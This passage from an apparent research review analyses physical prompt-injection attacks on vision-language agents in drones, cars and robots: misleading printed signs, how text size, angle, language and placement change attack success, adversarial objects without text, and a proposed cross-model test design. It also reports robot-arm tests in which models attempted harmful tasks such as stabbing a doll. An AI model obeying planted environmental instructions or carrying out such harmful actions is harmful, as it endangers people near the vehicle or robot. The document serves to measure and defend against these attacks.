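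A driving example does involve an order. GPT-4o recommended stopping when it saw an ordinary stop sign. When the researchers added a misleading sign to the scene, with the stop sign still in view, the model followed the added sign and recommended turning left. A single picture can't show how often this happens.

#### The same word in different colours

The driving agent that obeyed a word in some colours but not in others also comes from this study. A second sign with different wording also failed in the same scene.

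One failure and one success could partly be chance, so they don't prove that colour alone can control the agent. These models can give different answers to identical inputs, which is why the researchers ran DriveLM eleven times on each unaltered image and took the most common answer as the correct one. The headline ASRs also come from signs whose wording and colours the researchers selected together, so we can't tell from those rates how much the colours contributed.

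In simulated rain, GPT-4o's ASR stayed at about 72% in landing and fell from 91% to 80% in tracking, but InternVL's rose by about ten points in both tasks. Rain should make a sign harder to read, but it may also have hidden the people on the roof or made the cars harder to tell apart, leaving the text as the most usable evidence in the picture. Some of the rise could also be ordinary mistakes, which can't be ruled out because the rain tests don't include a rate without a sign.

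### Repeated views

The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* reports that the landing attack's success rate jumped from 68.1% on still images to 92% in a closed loop. This increase doesn't show that moving through a scene makes an agent more vulnerable, because the two tests also used different simulators and scenes. The still images came from CARLA and showed a crowded roof, while the closed-loop flights took place in AirSim, where the dangerous roof had debris on it. The 68.1% also seems to come from the earlier version of the paper, since the revised results table gives 72.8%.

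In the closed-loop test, the drone landed on the safer roof every time when there was no sign, but went to the dangerous roof in 92% of runs when there was one. This happened even though the altitude, viewing angle and lighting kept changing. However, the researchers replayed the same flight path each time, so the drone had little chance to react to the sign by moving to get a better look.

Repeated views could raise an attack's success rate even if the sign rarely works in any single view. If views were independent, a sign that works in 16% of them would work at least once in 58% of five-view encounters (1 − 0.84<sup>5</sup>). A sign that works in 73% of views would work at least once in 93% of two-view encounters, which is about the success rate in the closed-loop flights. For the reasons above, this match is not evidence that repetition explains the flights' success rate.

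Real views are not independent, though. If a model dismisses a sign's wording in one frame, it will probably dismiss it in the next. The harness may also keep earlier answers in the model's input, which makes the model more likely to repeat them.

How much repeated views increase the chance of a successful attack depends on why the attack fails. Suppose the sign works in every view in 16% of scenes and never works in the rest. The success rate is then 16% after one view or five. In a less extreme case, the sign might have a 30% chance per view in half the scenes and a 2% chance in the other half. The average per view is still 16%, but the chance of at least one success in five views is 46%, compared with 58% if every view had an independent 16% chance.

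One successful attack may not change the outcome. A car that receives a mistaken command to turn may receive the right command a fraction of a second later, before the wheels have moved far. The correction may come too late if a drone has already started to land on a crowded roof. It also comes too late if the mistaken action ends the task, as can happen in the navigation tests below, where the agent can declare the task complete at any step.

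A harness could also act only on the answer that most frames give. With five independent views and a 16% success rate in each, the attacker would win a majority only 3% of the time. But if the rate per view were 73%, voting would raise the attacker's success rate to 87%. So more views protect the agent only if the sign usually fails and the harness requires some agreement between frames.

### Text size, distance and angle

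In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly an attack becomes less effective as its sign becomes harder to see. They tested ten older models in simulated city and indoor settings. The models answered questions, planned tasks or gave directions, and the signs appeared on everyday objects such as paper bags. The attacker didn't know what the user would ask.

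An attack counted as successful if the response contained a target word from the sign. This is a loose standard, because a model could repeat the word while reporting what the sign said. Most success rates were above 70%. Claude 3.5 Haiku was the main exception, at 16% to 35%. Ling and colleagues suggest that it reads text in images less well, but they did not ask it to transcribe the signs.

The signs also addressed the agent by name, which probably made the attack more effective. In a small trial with four chatbots, all four ignored an instruction addressed to somebody else and followed one addressed to them. Two of them also followed an instruction addressed to nobody in particular. The signs looked alike, so whom the text appeared to address must have affected whether the chatbots followed it.

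The researchers then shrank the object carrying the text. These are the ASRs in the simulated city, by the share of the picture that the object filled:

| Model | 13% | 9% | 5% | 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92% | 92% | 84% | 8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 98% | 98% | 72% | 4% |
| Gemini 1 Pro | 98% | 68% | 22% | 0% |
| Gemini 1 Flash | 88% | 28% | 8% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 91% | 24% | 8% | 0% |
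| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72% | 22% | 0% | 0% |

These percentages are shares of the picture's area, so going from 13% to 3% makes the letters only about half as tall. Doubling the distance to the object would have much the same effect. As in the font-size study, each model has a threshold below which the attack hardly works, but here the thresholds differ enough to change which model is more vulnerable. Gemini 1 Pro was slightly more vulnerable than GPT-4o when the text was large, but GPT-4o was almost four times as vulnerable when the object filled 5% of the picture.

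This is good evidence for the capability explanation when text is small, but weaker evidence when text is large, because all six models were then vulnerable and the remaining differences between them don't follow the same order.

Ten volunteers also rated how readable the text was, but their ratings are a poor guide to what the models could read. They gave the text at 5% a score of 4 out of 5, yet four of the six models had ASRs of 22% or less at that size. Turning the text by 45 degrees did not lower the volunteers' score, but it roughly halved the ASR for most models. A readability check by people therefore can't replace a transcription test on the model.

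#### On a real vehicle

Ling and colleagues repeated the navigation test with a small ground vehicle in an office, on one floor of a building and on an outdoor road. The first three columns below are for different distances to the sign, and the last three are for different viewing angles.

| Model | 1 m | 3 m | 5 m | 0° | 45° | 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93% | 82% | 36% | 93% | 69% | 12% |
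| GPT-4 Turbo | 98% | 77% | 21% | 97% | 78% | 15% |
| Gemini 1 Pro | 96% | 85% | 31% | 99% | 71% | 9% |
| Gemini 1 Flash | 92% | 76% | 17% | 95% | 82% | 18% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 81% | 50% | 5% | 67% | 53% | 3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99% | 89% | 28% | 98% | 70% | 31% |

The attack is robust to viewpoint only up to about 45 degrees, although the paper describes it as highly robust. At 60 degrees, the attack success rate (ASR) fell to between 3% and 31%. A sign seen from that angle looks half as wide as it does head-on, so its letters are squeezed as well as slanted. The ASR against GPT-4o at 60 degrees was 61% in the simulated city and 76% indoors, but 12% on the real vehicle, so simulation can make an attack look much more robust than it is.

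The models also ranked differently in the simulator and on the real vehicle. Claude 3.5 Sonnet needed the largest text of the six models in the simulator, but it was the most vulnerable on the real vehicle at 3 metres. The simulated test of text size seems to have used questions rather than navigation, which may explain part of the change.

Darkness had little effect, as in the smart-glasses study, and attack success rates at night were still between 55% and 97%. Rough ground lowered them far more. The rate against GPT-4o was 93% on smooth indoor floors, 78% on brick and stone, and 30% on grass, where the camera shook most. The setting changed along with the surface, so motion blur may not explain the whole drop.

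The object carrying the text affected only some models. Gemini 1 Pro's ASR was 98% whether the text was on a bag, a book, a screen or a poster. Claude's fell from 98% on the bag to 43% on the poster, and Llama's fell from 60% on the bag to 5% on the screen. Claude and Llama may give more weight to text on some kinds of objects than on others, or the screen may just have been hard for Llama to read.

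The effect of language is easier to interpret. Changing the text from English to French lowered the ASR from 95% to 87% for GPT-4o, but from 98% to 24% for GPT-4 Turbo and from 92% to 18% for Llama. French uses almost the same letters as English, so difficulty recognizing the letters can't explain such large drops. The models probably understood the French text less well or were less likely to follow it. Burbano and colleagues also fooled GPT-4o with signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English, but GPT-4o was the model least affected by language in Ling and colleagues' tests.

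#### Approaching the sign

A robot that drives towards a sign gets both more views and better ones, and Ling and colleagues note that an attacker could exploit this by placing the sign along the expected route. Their figures allow a rough estimate of the effect. Llama's ASRs at 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 metres were 5%, 36%, 50%, 67% and 81%. If the five views were independent, the chance of at least one success on the way in would be

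$$1 - (0.95 \times 0.64 \times 0.50 \times 0.33 \times 0.19) = 0.98$$

If instead every encounter that succeeds at a longer distance also succeeds at 1 metre, the chance falls to 81%. The true figure is probably between the two. Both are far above the 5% chance from a single photograph at 5 metres, so a test at one fixed distance can badly understate the danger to an agent that keeps moving.

The same movement could also help the robot check a false sign, but these tests couldn't measure that benefit because the signs told the agent to say or do something unrelated to its task, and there was no hazard for it to notice.

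### Placement and false descriptions

Whether the text was on a wall, a table or the ground made little difference in the Shawshank study, but Li and Chen (2026) found in *Extended to Reality* that placement could matter a great deal. They put objects such as whiteboards and billboards into a virtual office, home and suburban neighbourhood. The text on these objects was meant to make a VLM misdescribe its surroundings, for instance by calling a neighbourhood a library.

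They scored attacks more strictly than Ling and colleagues did, counting an attack as failed if the response mentioned the sign but described the scene correctly. The camera either moved in straight lines between 50 points, looking in eight directions at each, or followed a route that a person had recorded while wandering around.

The table compares two ways of choosing an object's position and orientation: a helper model suggested one, or software compared several and chose the best. Each cell gives the ASR on the straight route, then on the human route.

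| Model describing the scene | One suggested placement | Best of several |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 51.8% / 54.1% | 63.4% / 65.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 46.4% / 52.8% | 66.5% / 64.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.5% / 28.8% | 61.5% / 57.5% |

Better placement roughly doubled the attack success rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash but raised GPT-4o mini's by less than a quarter. Gemini 2.5 Flash might be more sensitive to where text appears, but a different helper model suggested the placements for each model, so the two results aren't strictly comparable. The two routes gave similar results. Li and Chen suggest this is because the software favoured walls and signposts, which stay in view as the camera moves.

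They also compared kinds of wording. On GPT-4o mini, an explicit instruction to misdescribe the scene succeeded in 66.9% of cases, and a notice that only welcomed visitors to the false location succeeded in 44.6%. The second result is arguably not a failure, because a sign welcoming people to a library is normally good evidence of a library, and a visitor might well believe it too. It is more clearly a mistake when the rest of the picture shows lawns and parked cars.

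In real rooms and outdoor spaces, with signs that a person wrote out and put up, the attack success rate (ASR) was 55.8% for GPT-4o mini and 52.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. GPT-4o mini was more vulnerable than Gemini in the home (76.3% against 56.0%) but less vulnerable in the office (46.5% against 55.5%). The 216 test pictures included copies altered in five ways, such as by blurring or rotating them. If the researchers altered every photograph in all five ways, there were only 36 originals, or about twelve for each place, and the differences between places could easily be due to chance.

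#### Checking a sign against other views

Li and Chen also tried using the camera's movement as a defence. Their software compared consecutive frames to see whether an object's position, size and orientation changed naturally as the camera moved. If they didn't, the software told the model to ignore the text. The ASR fell from 63.1% to 50.9% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 65.1% to 50.4% for GPT-4o mini.

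The gain is modest because the check looks for text that doesn't belong in a three-dimensional scene, such as lettering that floats or slides across a wall. A real board screwed to the wall passes. To catch a false sign, an agent would have to use its other views to check whether the sign is true, for example by looking for bookshelves. Telling the model to ignore instructions in the image worked better than comparing frames, but it still left ASRs of 43% to 49%.

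### Objects with no words on them

An object can hijack a navigation agent without carrying any text. *Hijacking Vision-and-Language Navigation Agents with Adversarial Environmental Attacks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who used access to the internals of the agent's model to design the surface of a three-dimensional object. Agents that encountered the object stopped early or followed a route of several steps that the attacker had chosen. The object also worked on instructions and paths that the researchers had not used to design it.

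The result resembles that of Chang and colleagues' study, in which optimised noise took control of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The agent reads no text, so neither legibility nor training on whose instructions to follow explains the failure, and painting over text would not prevent it. But an attacker needs far less knowledge to use a printed sign than to carry out an attack that requires the model's weights.

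Wordless attacks don't always transfer well to VLMs that reason in words. Burbano and colleagues designed a patterned patch for the landing task using the internals of LLaVA-1.6. The patch raised the ASR from 0% to only 10% when it covered 5.5% of the picture, and to only 40% when it covered 64%, which would be impractical on a real roof. The researchers suggest that the model's step-by-step reasoning protects it, whereas a written sign can mislead that reasoning. Their written signs targeted different models, so the two sets of results are only loosely comparable.

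#### Models that output movements directly

Most of the agents in this section answer in words or choose from a short list of actions, and other software turns their output into movement. A *vision-language-action (VLA) model* outputs the robot's movements directly. Developers often build one from a VLM that can read, so it might inherit a tendency to follow written instructions. But its training on recorded robot movements may include few cases in which words on a wall should change what the arm does, which could weaken that tendency. The results for GPT-4o and InternVL can't show which effect is stronger.

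A low ASR on a VLA model would also be hard to interpret. A test of typed requests illustrates this. Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* reports that Robocurve, a company that evaluates robot intelligence, asked three models in September 2026 to carry out five dangerous tasks, such as putting a screwdriver into a toaster, with a pair of real robot arms. Each model had 100 trials.

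| Model | Attempted | Completed | Completed, if attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97 | 60 | 62% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 80 | 34 | 43% |
| MolmoAct2 | 71 | 6 | 8% |

MolmoAct2, a VLA model from the research institute Ai2, completed the fewest harmful tasks, but Robocurve attributes this to lack of ability rather than safety. In an earlier test of harmless tasks, it had completed none out of 100. Digital Trends' *Worrying tests show AI robots following dangerous instructions like stabbing* adds that the model has no way to refuse in words, so its failure to act can't be counted as a refusal.

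The last column measures the fourth stage, as the completion rates for screen agents did. If a sign led Claude Fable 5.1 to attempt a harmful action in 90% of trials, and it succeeded as often as it did here, it would complete the action in about 38% of trials. Its 43% success rate here is probably slightly low, because 25 of the 300 trials across the three models ended when an arm overheated, and Robocurve scored most of these as failed attempts.

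### When a robot sees less

Robocurve's next experiment, from November 2026, suggests that a worse camera can make an agent much more dangerous, even if it also makes signs harder to read. According to ASCII.jp's *人形をリンゴに見せると、AIロボットは刃物で刺そうとする？* (2026), five VLMs controlled two robot arms using camera images, and a user asked them to do five harmful tasks. One request was to stab the object on the table, which was a doll. The researchers ran 300 trials each with unaltered video, blurred video, and video altered to make the scene look harmless, for example by replacing the doll with an apple.

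The models attempted the harmful action in 81 trials with clear video (27%), 263 with blurred video (88%) and 291 with altered video (97%). In the doll task, the typed request was only to stab an object, so only the picture gave the models a reason to refuse. Blurring removed much of that reason but left the request unchanged.

These scenes contained no planted signs, and the order came from the user, so the figures don't measure how often instructions placed in the environment succeed. ASCII.jp also gives only totals across the five models, which could hide large differences between them. But the same problem would arise with a sign, because blur that keeps a drone from reading a false notice on a roof could also keep it from seeing the people standing there. If the notice is in large letters, the drone may still be able to read it when the people are too blurred to recognize.

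## How to test the question across models

The Shawshank question is whether models that respond more strongly to what they see are easier to hijack, and whether the answer depends on how the agent interacts with its surroundings. No known study has measured both properties in enough models to answer either part. The Shawshank results link vulnerability to planning skill in only six models, and Li and colleagues checked legibility with a separate text-recognition model. A better study would first measure each property on harmless material, then show all the models the same signs in more than one harness.

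### Measuring each property without an attack

If researchers measured visual sensitivity by how often a model obeys signs, the measure would correlate with the attack success rate (ASR) by definition. Visual sensitivity and interaction with surroundings therefore each need a separate test that contains no attack.

To measure legibility, researchers could put harmless text, such as a delivery list, where the signs will later go, at the same sizes and in the same light. The model would transcribe the text from the images its harness supplies, because some harnesses shrink images. The words should be hard to guess, or a model could complete a familiar phrase after reading only half of it. Chang and colleagues tested reading on the injected signs, some of which asked for unsafe edits, so a model that declined to repeat such a sign would have looked like a poor reader.

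Measuring image reliance requires a harmless conflict between an image and text, such as a photograph of a red mug with a typed note that calls it blue. Researchers would present the photograph alone, the note alone and then both, and estimate the two weights in the equation that Barua and colleagues used. They should also swap the order of the photograph and the note. For commercial models that don't provide answer probabilities, researchers can estimate them by asking the same question many times and counting the answers.

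A second version would use conflicting instructions, such as the requests to reply in French and in German that Zhang and colleagues gave their models. This version is closer to the case of an instruction on a sign, since a model may rely on images for facts without following instructions in them. But it also measures almost the same thing as the outcome, the ASR. If it predicted the ASR well, that would mostly show that models treat harmless and harmful instructions in images alike, without explaining why.

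Researchers can test how a model responds to the appearance of text only if the model can read it, so they would use text that the model transcribes almost perfectly. Suppose a user asks for a place to have lunch, and two posters in the scene advertise similar cafés. Researchers could change the colour, size or position of one poster and record how often the model recommends that café. The variance between versions minus the variance expected from chance is a better measure of the effect than the gap between the most and least successful versions, because chance alone produces a gap. With twelve versions, 100 trials of each and a true rate of 50% for every version, the expected gap is about 16 percentage points.

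Planning skill is the success rate on ordinary tasks in scenes without signs. In some of these tasks, the user should request the same action that the misleading sign will later call for. Otherwise a model that cannot perform the action will look as if it resisted the sign.

Environmental interaction needs no such test, because the researchers set it themselves when they choose the harness.

### Crossing models, harnesses and scenes

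In the main experiment, every model would run in at least two harnesses. One would supply a single view before the model plans, and the other would let the agent move and take up to ten views. The permitted actions, step limits and system prompt should be identical so that they don't confound the effect of the number of views. Both harnesses would carry out the plan in a simulator.

Each scene would appear in four conditions. Suppose the user asks a robot to take a parcel through a door to an office:

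| Condition | What the camera sees | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| No text | The door | How often the agent goes elsewhere by itself |
| Neutral text | The door and a poster about a staff lunch | Distraction by text in general |
| Helpful sign | A notice that the door is locked and parcels go to the loading bay; the door has a padlock | Response to a sign the agent should heed |
| Misleading sign | The same notice; the door stands open | Response to a sign the agent should not heed |

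The two signs have the same wording, as in the three road scenes that Chang and colleagues describe, so the agent can distinguish them only by their surroundings. People who see the same views should mostly agree on which sign to follow; otherwise, the test has no right answer. A padlock alone might also make the agent go to the loading bay, so the scenes with no text and those with neutral text need both versions of the door. With 30 models, two harnesses, 40 scenes and these six versions of each scene, running every combination once takes 14,400 trials. In *MMJailBench*, Wang and colleagues ran a larger crossed design on each of sixteen models, though without an agent that could act.

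#### Choosing the signs

Researchers should write the signs before testing any model, or develop them on models that are not in the study, because signs tuned on a weak model could make all the strong models look equally safe. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 464 people made about 271,000 attempts to attack 13 models. Attacks that had worked on the most robust models also worked in 44% to 81% of tries against other models, but attacks that had worked on vulnerable models rarely worked on robust ones.

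The signs must also leave the user's task possible. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found a case in AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark for software agents, where this was not so. The user asked the agent to pay a bill, but the injected text had replaced the bill's contents, so the agent could not have finished the task even if it had resisted the attack. A sign that hides the parcel or the door handle would cause the same problem.

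A test would need more than one sign per condition and more than one place for text to enter the agent's input, because models react differently to both content and placement. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) ran 13 language models on AgentDojo and put identical attack text in either a software tool's output or its description. Moving the text from the output to the description raised the attack success rate from 8.8% to 74.6% for Gemini 3 Flash but lowered it from 54.9% to 6.8% for GPT-4.1.

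Of the 78 pairs of models, 35 changed order between the two places. If the two rankings were unrelated, about 39 pairs would change order. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones) is therefore only about 0.10, a figure not given in the paper. These attacks were typed text, so they don't show that model rankings would be as unstable for signs. Testing that requires more than one harness.

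#### Recording each stage

For every trial, researchers would record separately whether the model saw the instruction, read it, adopted it and carried it out. The simulator can supply the first and last. To check reading without drawing the model's attention to the sign, researchers can copy the conversation after the model has made its plan and ask the copy what text it saw, while the original run continues undisturbed. The copy's answer may still overstate what the model noticed while planning, because the question prompts it to look again.

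Someone or something has to judge whether a written plan adopts the sign's instruction, and the judge's mistakes can create differences between models. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, express the problem as follows. If α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes, then the expected measured rate is

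$$E(\mathrm{ASR}) = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

In their example, attacks succeed half the time on both of two systems, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's outputs correctly, but the measured success rates are 60% and 46%. This happens if, for instance, the judge recognises 90% of successes and wrongly counts 30% of failures as successes for the first system, but recognises 76% of successes and wrongly counts 16% of failures for the second. A judge with good overall accuracy can therefore distort the comparison, so people should check a sample of its decisions for every model. They should do this separately for the two harnesses, because an agent that takes ten steps leaves a longer record to judge than one that writes a single plan.

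The attack must also get the same number of attempts against every model. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison of two jailbreak methods with reported success rates of 89% and 31%. The first method got 392 responses to each harmful request and needed only one to succeed, while the second got a single response. A request with a 1% chance of success per response would succeed at least once in 392 responses 98% of the time. When an agent sees a sign ten times, the attack also gets something like ten attempts, but this repeated exposure is part of what the many-view harness is meant to test. The researchers should count one result per run, however many views it contains.

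### A regression with models, families and scenes

The basic analysis would use the trials with misleading signs. Let *y* be 1 if the agent did what the sign called for and 0 if it did not. For model *m* in harness *h* and scene *s*, a mixed-effects logistic regression might be:

$$\mathrm{logit}\,P(y_{mhs}=1) = \alpha + \beta_L L_m + \beta_R R_m + \beta_A A_m + \beta_P P_m + \gamma H_h + H_h(\delta_L L_m + \delta_R R_m + \delta_A A_m) + f_{k(m)} + u_m + v_m H_h + w_s$$

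The logit is the logarithm of the odds, *P*/(1 − *P*). It keeps the predicted probability between 0 and 1.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| α | Log odds for an average model in an average scene with one view |
| *L*, *R*, *A*, *P* | The model's legibility, image reliance, response to appearance and planning skill |
| β | How much each of these predictors matters with one view |
| *H*, γ | *H* is 0 for one view and 1 for many; γ is the effect of many views on an average model |
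| δ | How much the importance of a predictor changes with many views |
| *f* | What the models of family *k* share beyond the predictors |
| *u* | What is peculiar to one model |
| *v* | How far one model's response to the harness differs from what the other terms predict |
| *w* | How easily a particular scene and its sign mislead agents in general |

Researchers would put the four predictors on a common scale, where 0 is the average model and 1 is one standard deviation above it. If β<sub>L</sub> were 0.7, a model that reads one standard deviation better would have about twice the odds of following the sign, so a 20% chance would become about 33%.

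The δ terms address the second half of the Shawshank question. A negative δ<sub>L</sub> would mean that legibility matters less when the agent can move. This could happen if models that read text poorly compensate by moving closer to the sign. A positive δ<sub>R</sub> would mean that seeing the sign repeatedly does the most harm to models that already give images a lot of weight.

The last four terms are random effects. The regression treats their values as draws from a bell-shaped distribution and estimates how widely they spread. They are necessary because 40 trials on one model are not 40 independent pieces of evidence about models in general. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a study of language models' knowledge in many languages, uses similar terms for model families and test items, and warns that confidence intervals come out too narrow without them. Its regression also lets the effect of model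 size differ between families. A study of signs could let the effect of legibility differ in the same way if it had enough families.

The *v* term has a precedent in *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), which analysed 29,923 results from 54 models and 13 scaffolds (harnesses). It includes a term for how well a model suits a scaffold on a given benchmark. Such effects can change the ranking of models even when their average performance stays the same.

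Some models may never follow a misleading sign, as GPT-5 and DeepSeek-VL-7B never did in the tests by Chang and colleagues. The coefficients in ordinary logistic regression can then grow without limit, a problem called separation. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) addressed this by using a version that penalises very large coefficients. The penalty keeps the estimates finite but also partly determines them for such models, so researchers should try more than one penalty.

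One could also run the same regression separately for each stage, with reading, adoption or completion as the outcome. Planning skill should matter most for completion. If it predicted adoption just as well, that would suggest that a broader trait, such as readiness to follow instructions, explains both.

### Why the number of models limits the study

The predictors describe models, so the study learns about them mainly by adding models. To detect a true correlation ρ between a predictor and vulnerability with 80% power, using the usual 5% significance level, a study needs roughly

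$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{\operatorname{arctanh}\rho}\right)^2 + 3$$

independent models. Power is the chance of detecting the correlation if it exists. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%, and arctanh is the transformation behind the confidence interval for the Shawshank correlation. For ρ = 0.5, it equals 0.549, which gives *n* ≈ 29. A correlation of 0.3 would take about 85 models. With six models, a study has an 80% chance of detecting only correlations above about 0.92.

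Running more trials per model soon does little to improve the measured correlation. Suppose models' true success rates have a mean of 30% and a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. With 50 trials per model, each measured rate has a standard error of about 6.5 points, and a true correlation of 0.50 shrinks to about 0.48. With 500 trials, the standard error is 2 points and the correlation is almost exactly 0.50. Going from 500 to 5,000 trials would hardly change it.

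Sakib and colleagues were limited by their number of models. Their 6,830 attack attempts established beyond reasonable doubt that their 13 models responded differently to the two locations of the text. They also used the location where each model was more vulnerable on three sets of tasks to predict where it would be more vulnerable on a fourth, and were right in 76.9% of cases. When they allowed for having only 13 models, the 95% interval ran from about 60% to 92%. Choosing the location this way raised the attack success rate by 6.6 points on average, with an interval from −1.5 to 18.2. They had enough attempts to describe those 13 models, but another model could easily behave differently.

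#### Models that resemble each other

The formula assumes that the models are independent, but many are not. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) found similar patterns of vulnerability in models from the same developer, such as Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* concluded that a model's family and training affected robustness more than its general capability did.

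If a study has *m* models from each family, the equivalent number of independent models is roughly

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\,r_x r_y}$$

Here *r<sub>x</sub>* is the correlation on the predictor between two models from the same family, and *r<sub>y</sub>* is the same correlation for the part of vulnerability that the predictor doesn't explain. If *r<sub>x</sub>* = 0.6 and *r<sub>y</sub>* = 0.5, 30 models, five from each of six families, are equivalent to about 14 independent models. Matching 29 independent models would require about 64 models in families of five.

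One model from each of 29 families would be better, but there may not be 29 capable families that were developed independently. Different companies' models can share an encoder or training data, or even be built on the same earlier model. Such a study will probably have fewer models than it needs, so not finding a correlation would be weak evidence that none exists.

The predictors will also be correlated with each other, because newer models tend to read and plan better. If legibility and planning skill were correlated at 0.8 across models, the standard errors of their coefficients would be about 1.7 times as large as if they were unrelated. Around 30 models is a small sample for a regression with four predictors and three interactions. The researchers should name one or two main predictions in advance and treat the rest as exploratory.

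### Changing one thing within a model

Experiments on a single model avoid many of these problems because its developer, size and training stay fixed while researchers change one condition. Such experiments can show that a property affects vulnerability, and the comparison across models can then show how much of the variation in vulnerability among existing models that property explains.

Image resolution is the simplest thing to change. Balakrishnan and colleagues varied font size within each of four models, and a study of agents could do the same with signs. It should change only the lettering and leave the rest of the scene sharp, because shrinking or blurring the whole image might also make the agent lose sight of the padlock or of a person in its path.

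Researchers can also supply a typed transcript of all the text in the scene. If a model fails to follow signs because it misreads them, a correct transcript should make it follow them more often. But a transcript, like the observation agent, also draws attention to the sign, so the study needs the version in which the prompt only tells the model where to look. Another version would give the model an enlarged picture of the sign, so that the words are easy to read but remain an image.

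Exchanging harnesses means running every model in every harness on the same cases, which VPI-Bench did not do. A fair test would also have to separate the effect of the number of views from the effect of letting the agent choose them. Researchers could let one copy of a model explore, record what it saw, and show the same frames in the same order to a second copy that cannot move. If both copies followed the sign's instructions equally often, the effect would come from the views. If the exploring copy followed them less often, being able to go and check would have helped.

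Checkpoints, versions of a model saved during training, can show when vulnerability appears. If the model got better at reading signs early in training but began to follow them only after instruction tuning, better reading could not be the whole cause. Many other things change between checkpoints, so a better test would train copies of one checkpoint on different tasks: reading scene text, following harmless instructions in images, or ranking instructions by their source. Each copy should get the same number of examples.

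Each condition would need more than one trained model, because training involves chance. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, trained 72 models separately, three for each of 24 conditions, and included a random effect for each run in its statistical analysis. The same approach could provide the independent models that the commercial market lacks, but they would probably have to be small, and the smallest models often ignore signs that larger ones follow.

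### Controlling for reading and planning

Researchers can miss part of an effect if they control for legibility and planning skill in every regression and treat what remains as the real effect. Suppose better training on images raises a model's reading rate from 50% to 90%, and the model adopts 30% of the instructions it reads, both before and after. The share of all signs it adopts rises from 15% to 27%, so a robot that uses the newer model is nearly twice as easy to hijack. If the researchers look only at trials in which the model read the sign, the rate is 30% both times and the training seems to have had no effect.

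The rise from 15% to 27% is the total effect of the training, and the unchanged 30% shows that all of it came through reading. A study of signs should report both figures, as *MMJailBench* did.

Counting only the signs each model has read can also produce a difference where none exists. Suppose two models would each adopt the instruction on a large sign in 40% of cases and on a small sign in 10%, if they could read it. The first model can read only the large signs, so its adoption rate after reading is 40%. The second reads equal numbers of large and small signs, so its rate is 25%. The second model appears more cautious, although both would respond the same way to any sign they could read. To avoid this, researchers should compare the models on signs that both can read.

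Planning raises a similar problem because an agent must use images well to plan a route around furniture, so undisturbed planning skill is partly a measure of visual ability. Controlling for planning would therefore also remove some of the effect of visual sensitivity. The researchers should report the coefficient for each visual predictor both without and with planning in the regression. If the coefficient falls when planning is added, visual sensitivity may affect vulnerability through planning, or planning may be a separate cause that is correlated with good vision. The within-model experiments can help distinguish between these explanations.

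### Telling signs apart and willingness to follow them

Signal-detection theory separates how well a model tells helpful signs from others and how willing it is to follow signs in general. It assumes that each sign gives the model some amount of evidence that following it is right, that helpful signs give more evidence on average, and that the model follows a sign when the evidence passes a threshold.

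Following a helpful sign counts as a *hit* and following a misleading one as a *false alarm*. If *H* and *F* are the two rates and *z* converts a rate into the corresponding point on the standard normal curve, then:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

The first quantity, *d′*, is the distance between the two kinds of sign, in standard deviations. It is 0 if the model cannot tell them apart. The second, the criterion *c*, rises as the model becomes less willing to follow any sign, and is 0 if the threshold lies halfway between the two kinds.

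Applied to the results that Chang and colleagues reported without any defence, the formulas give these values, which are not in the paper:

| Model | Helpful signs followed | Misleading signs followed | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 8.0% | 1.79 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45.3% | 5.5% | 1.48 | 0.86 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 11.5% | −0.12 | 1.26 |

Gemini has the lowest ASR of the three models, but its *d′* is no better than GPT-4o's. It follows fewer misleading signs because it has a stronger bias against following signs in general. Claude has the strongest bias but still follows the most misleading signs, because it hardly distinguishes them from helpful ones. Strengthening that bias would reduce Claude's ASR, but Claude would also stop following the few helpful signs it follows now, so it needs a higher *d′* instead.

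With the observation agent added, Claude's criterion fell from 1.26 to 0.56, while its *d′* stayed close to zero (−0.02). Warning labels had a similar but milder effect on GPT-4o. In the paper's separate comparison of wordings, they lowered its criterion from 0.64 to 0.25 and its *d′* from 1.57 to 1.27.

The values are illustrative. If the rates come from about 100 helpful and 150 misleading signs, the difference in *d′* between GPT-4o and Gemini is barely larger than its standard error, and Claude's *d′* is compatible with zero. The 1.57 above comes from the lower of the paper's two rates for GPT-4o on plain helpful signs.

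More importantly, the two kinds of sign had different content, and some of the misleading ones called for unsafe edits. A model could get a high *d′* by refusing unsafe edits no matter who requested them, without understanding which signs deserve trust. The parcel experiment therefore uses the same notice in both conditions.

Rates of exactly zero are also a problem because they make *z* infinite. A common remedy is to add half a case to the signs followed and one case to the total. GPT-5 followed 3.7% of helpful signs and no misleading ones, which gives a *d′* of about 1.0 with this correction. If it had followed one misleading sign, its *d′* would have been about 0.6. Models that follow almost no signs therefore need many more trials for a reliable *d′*.

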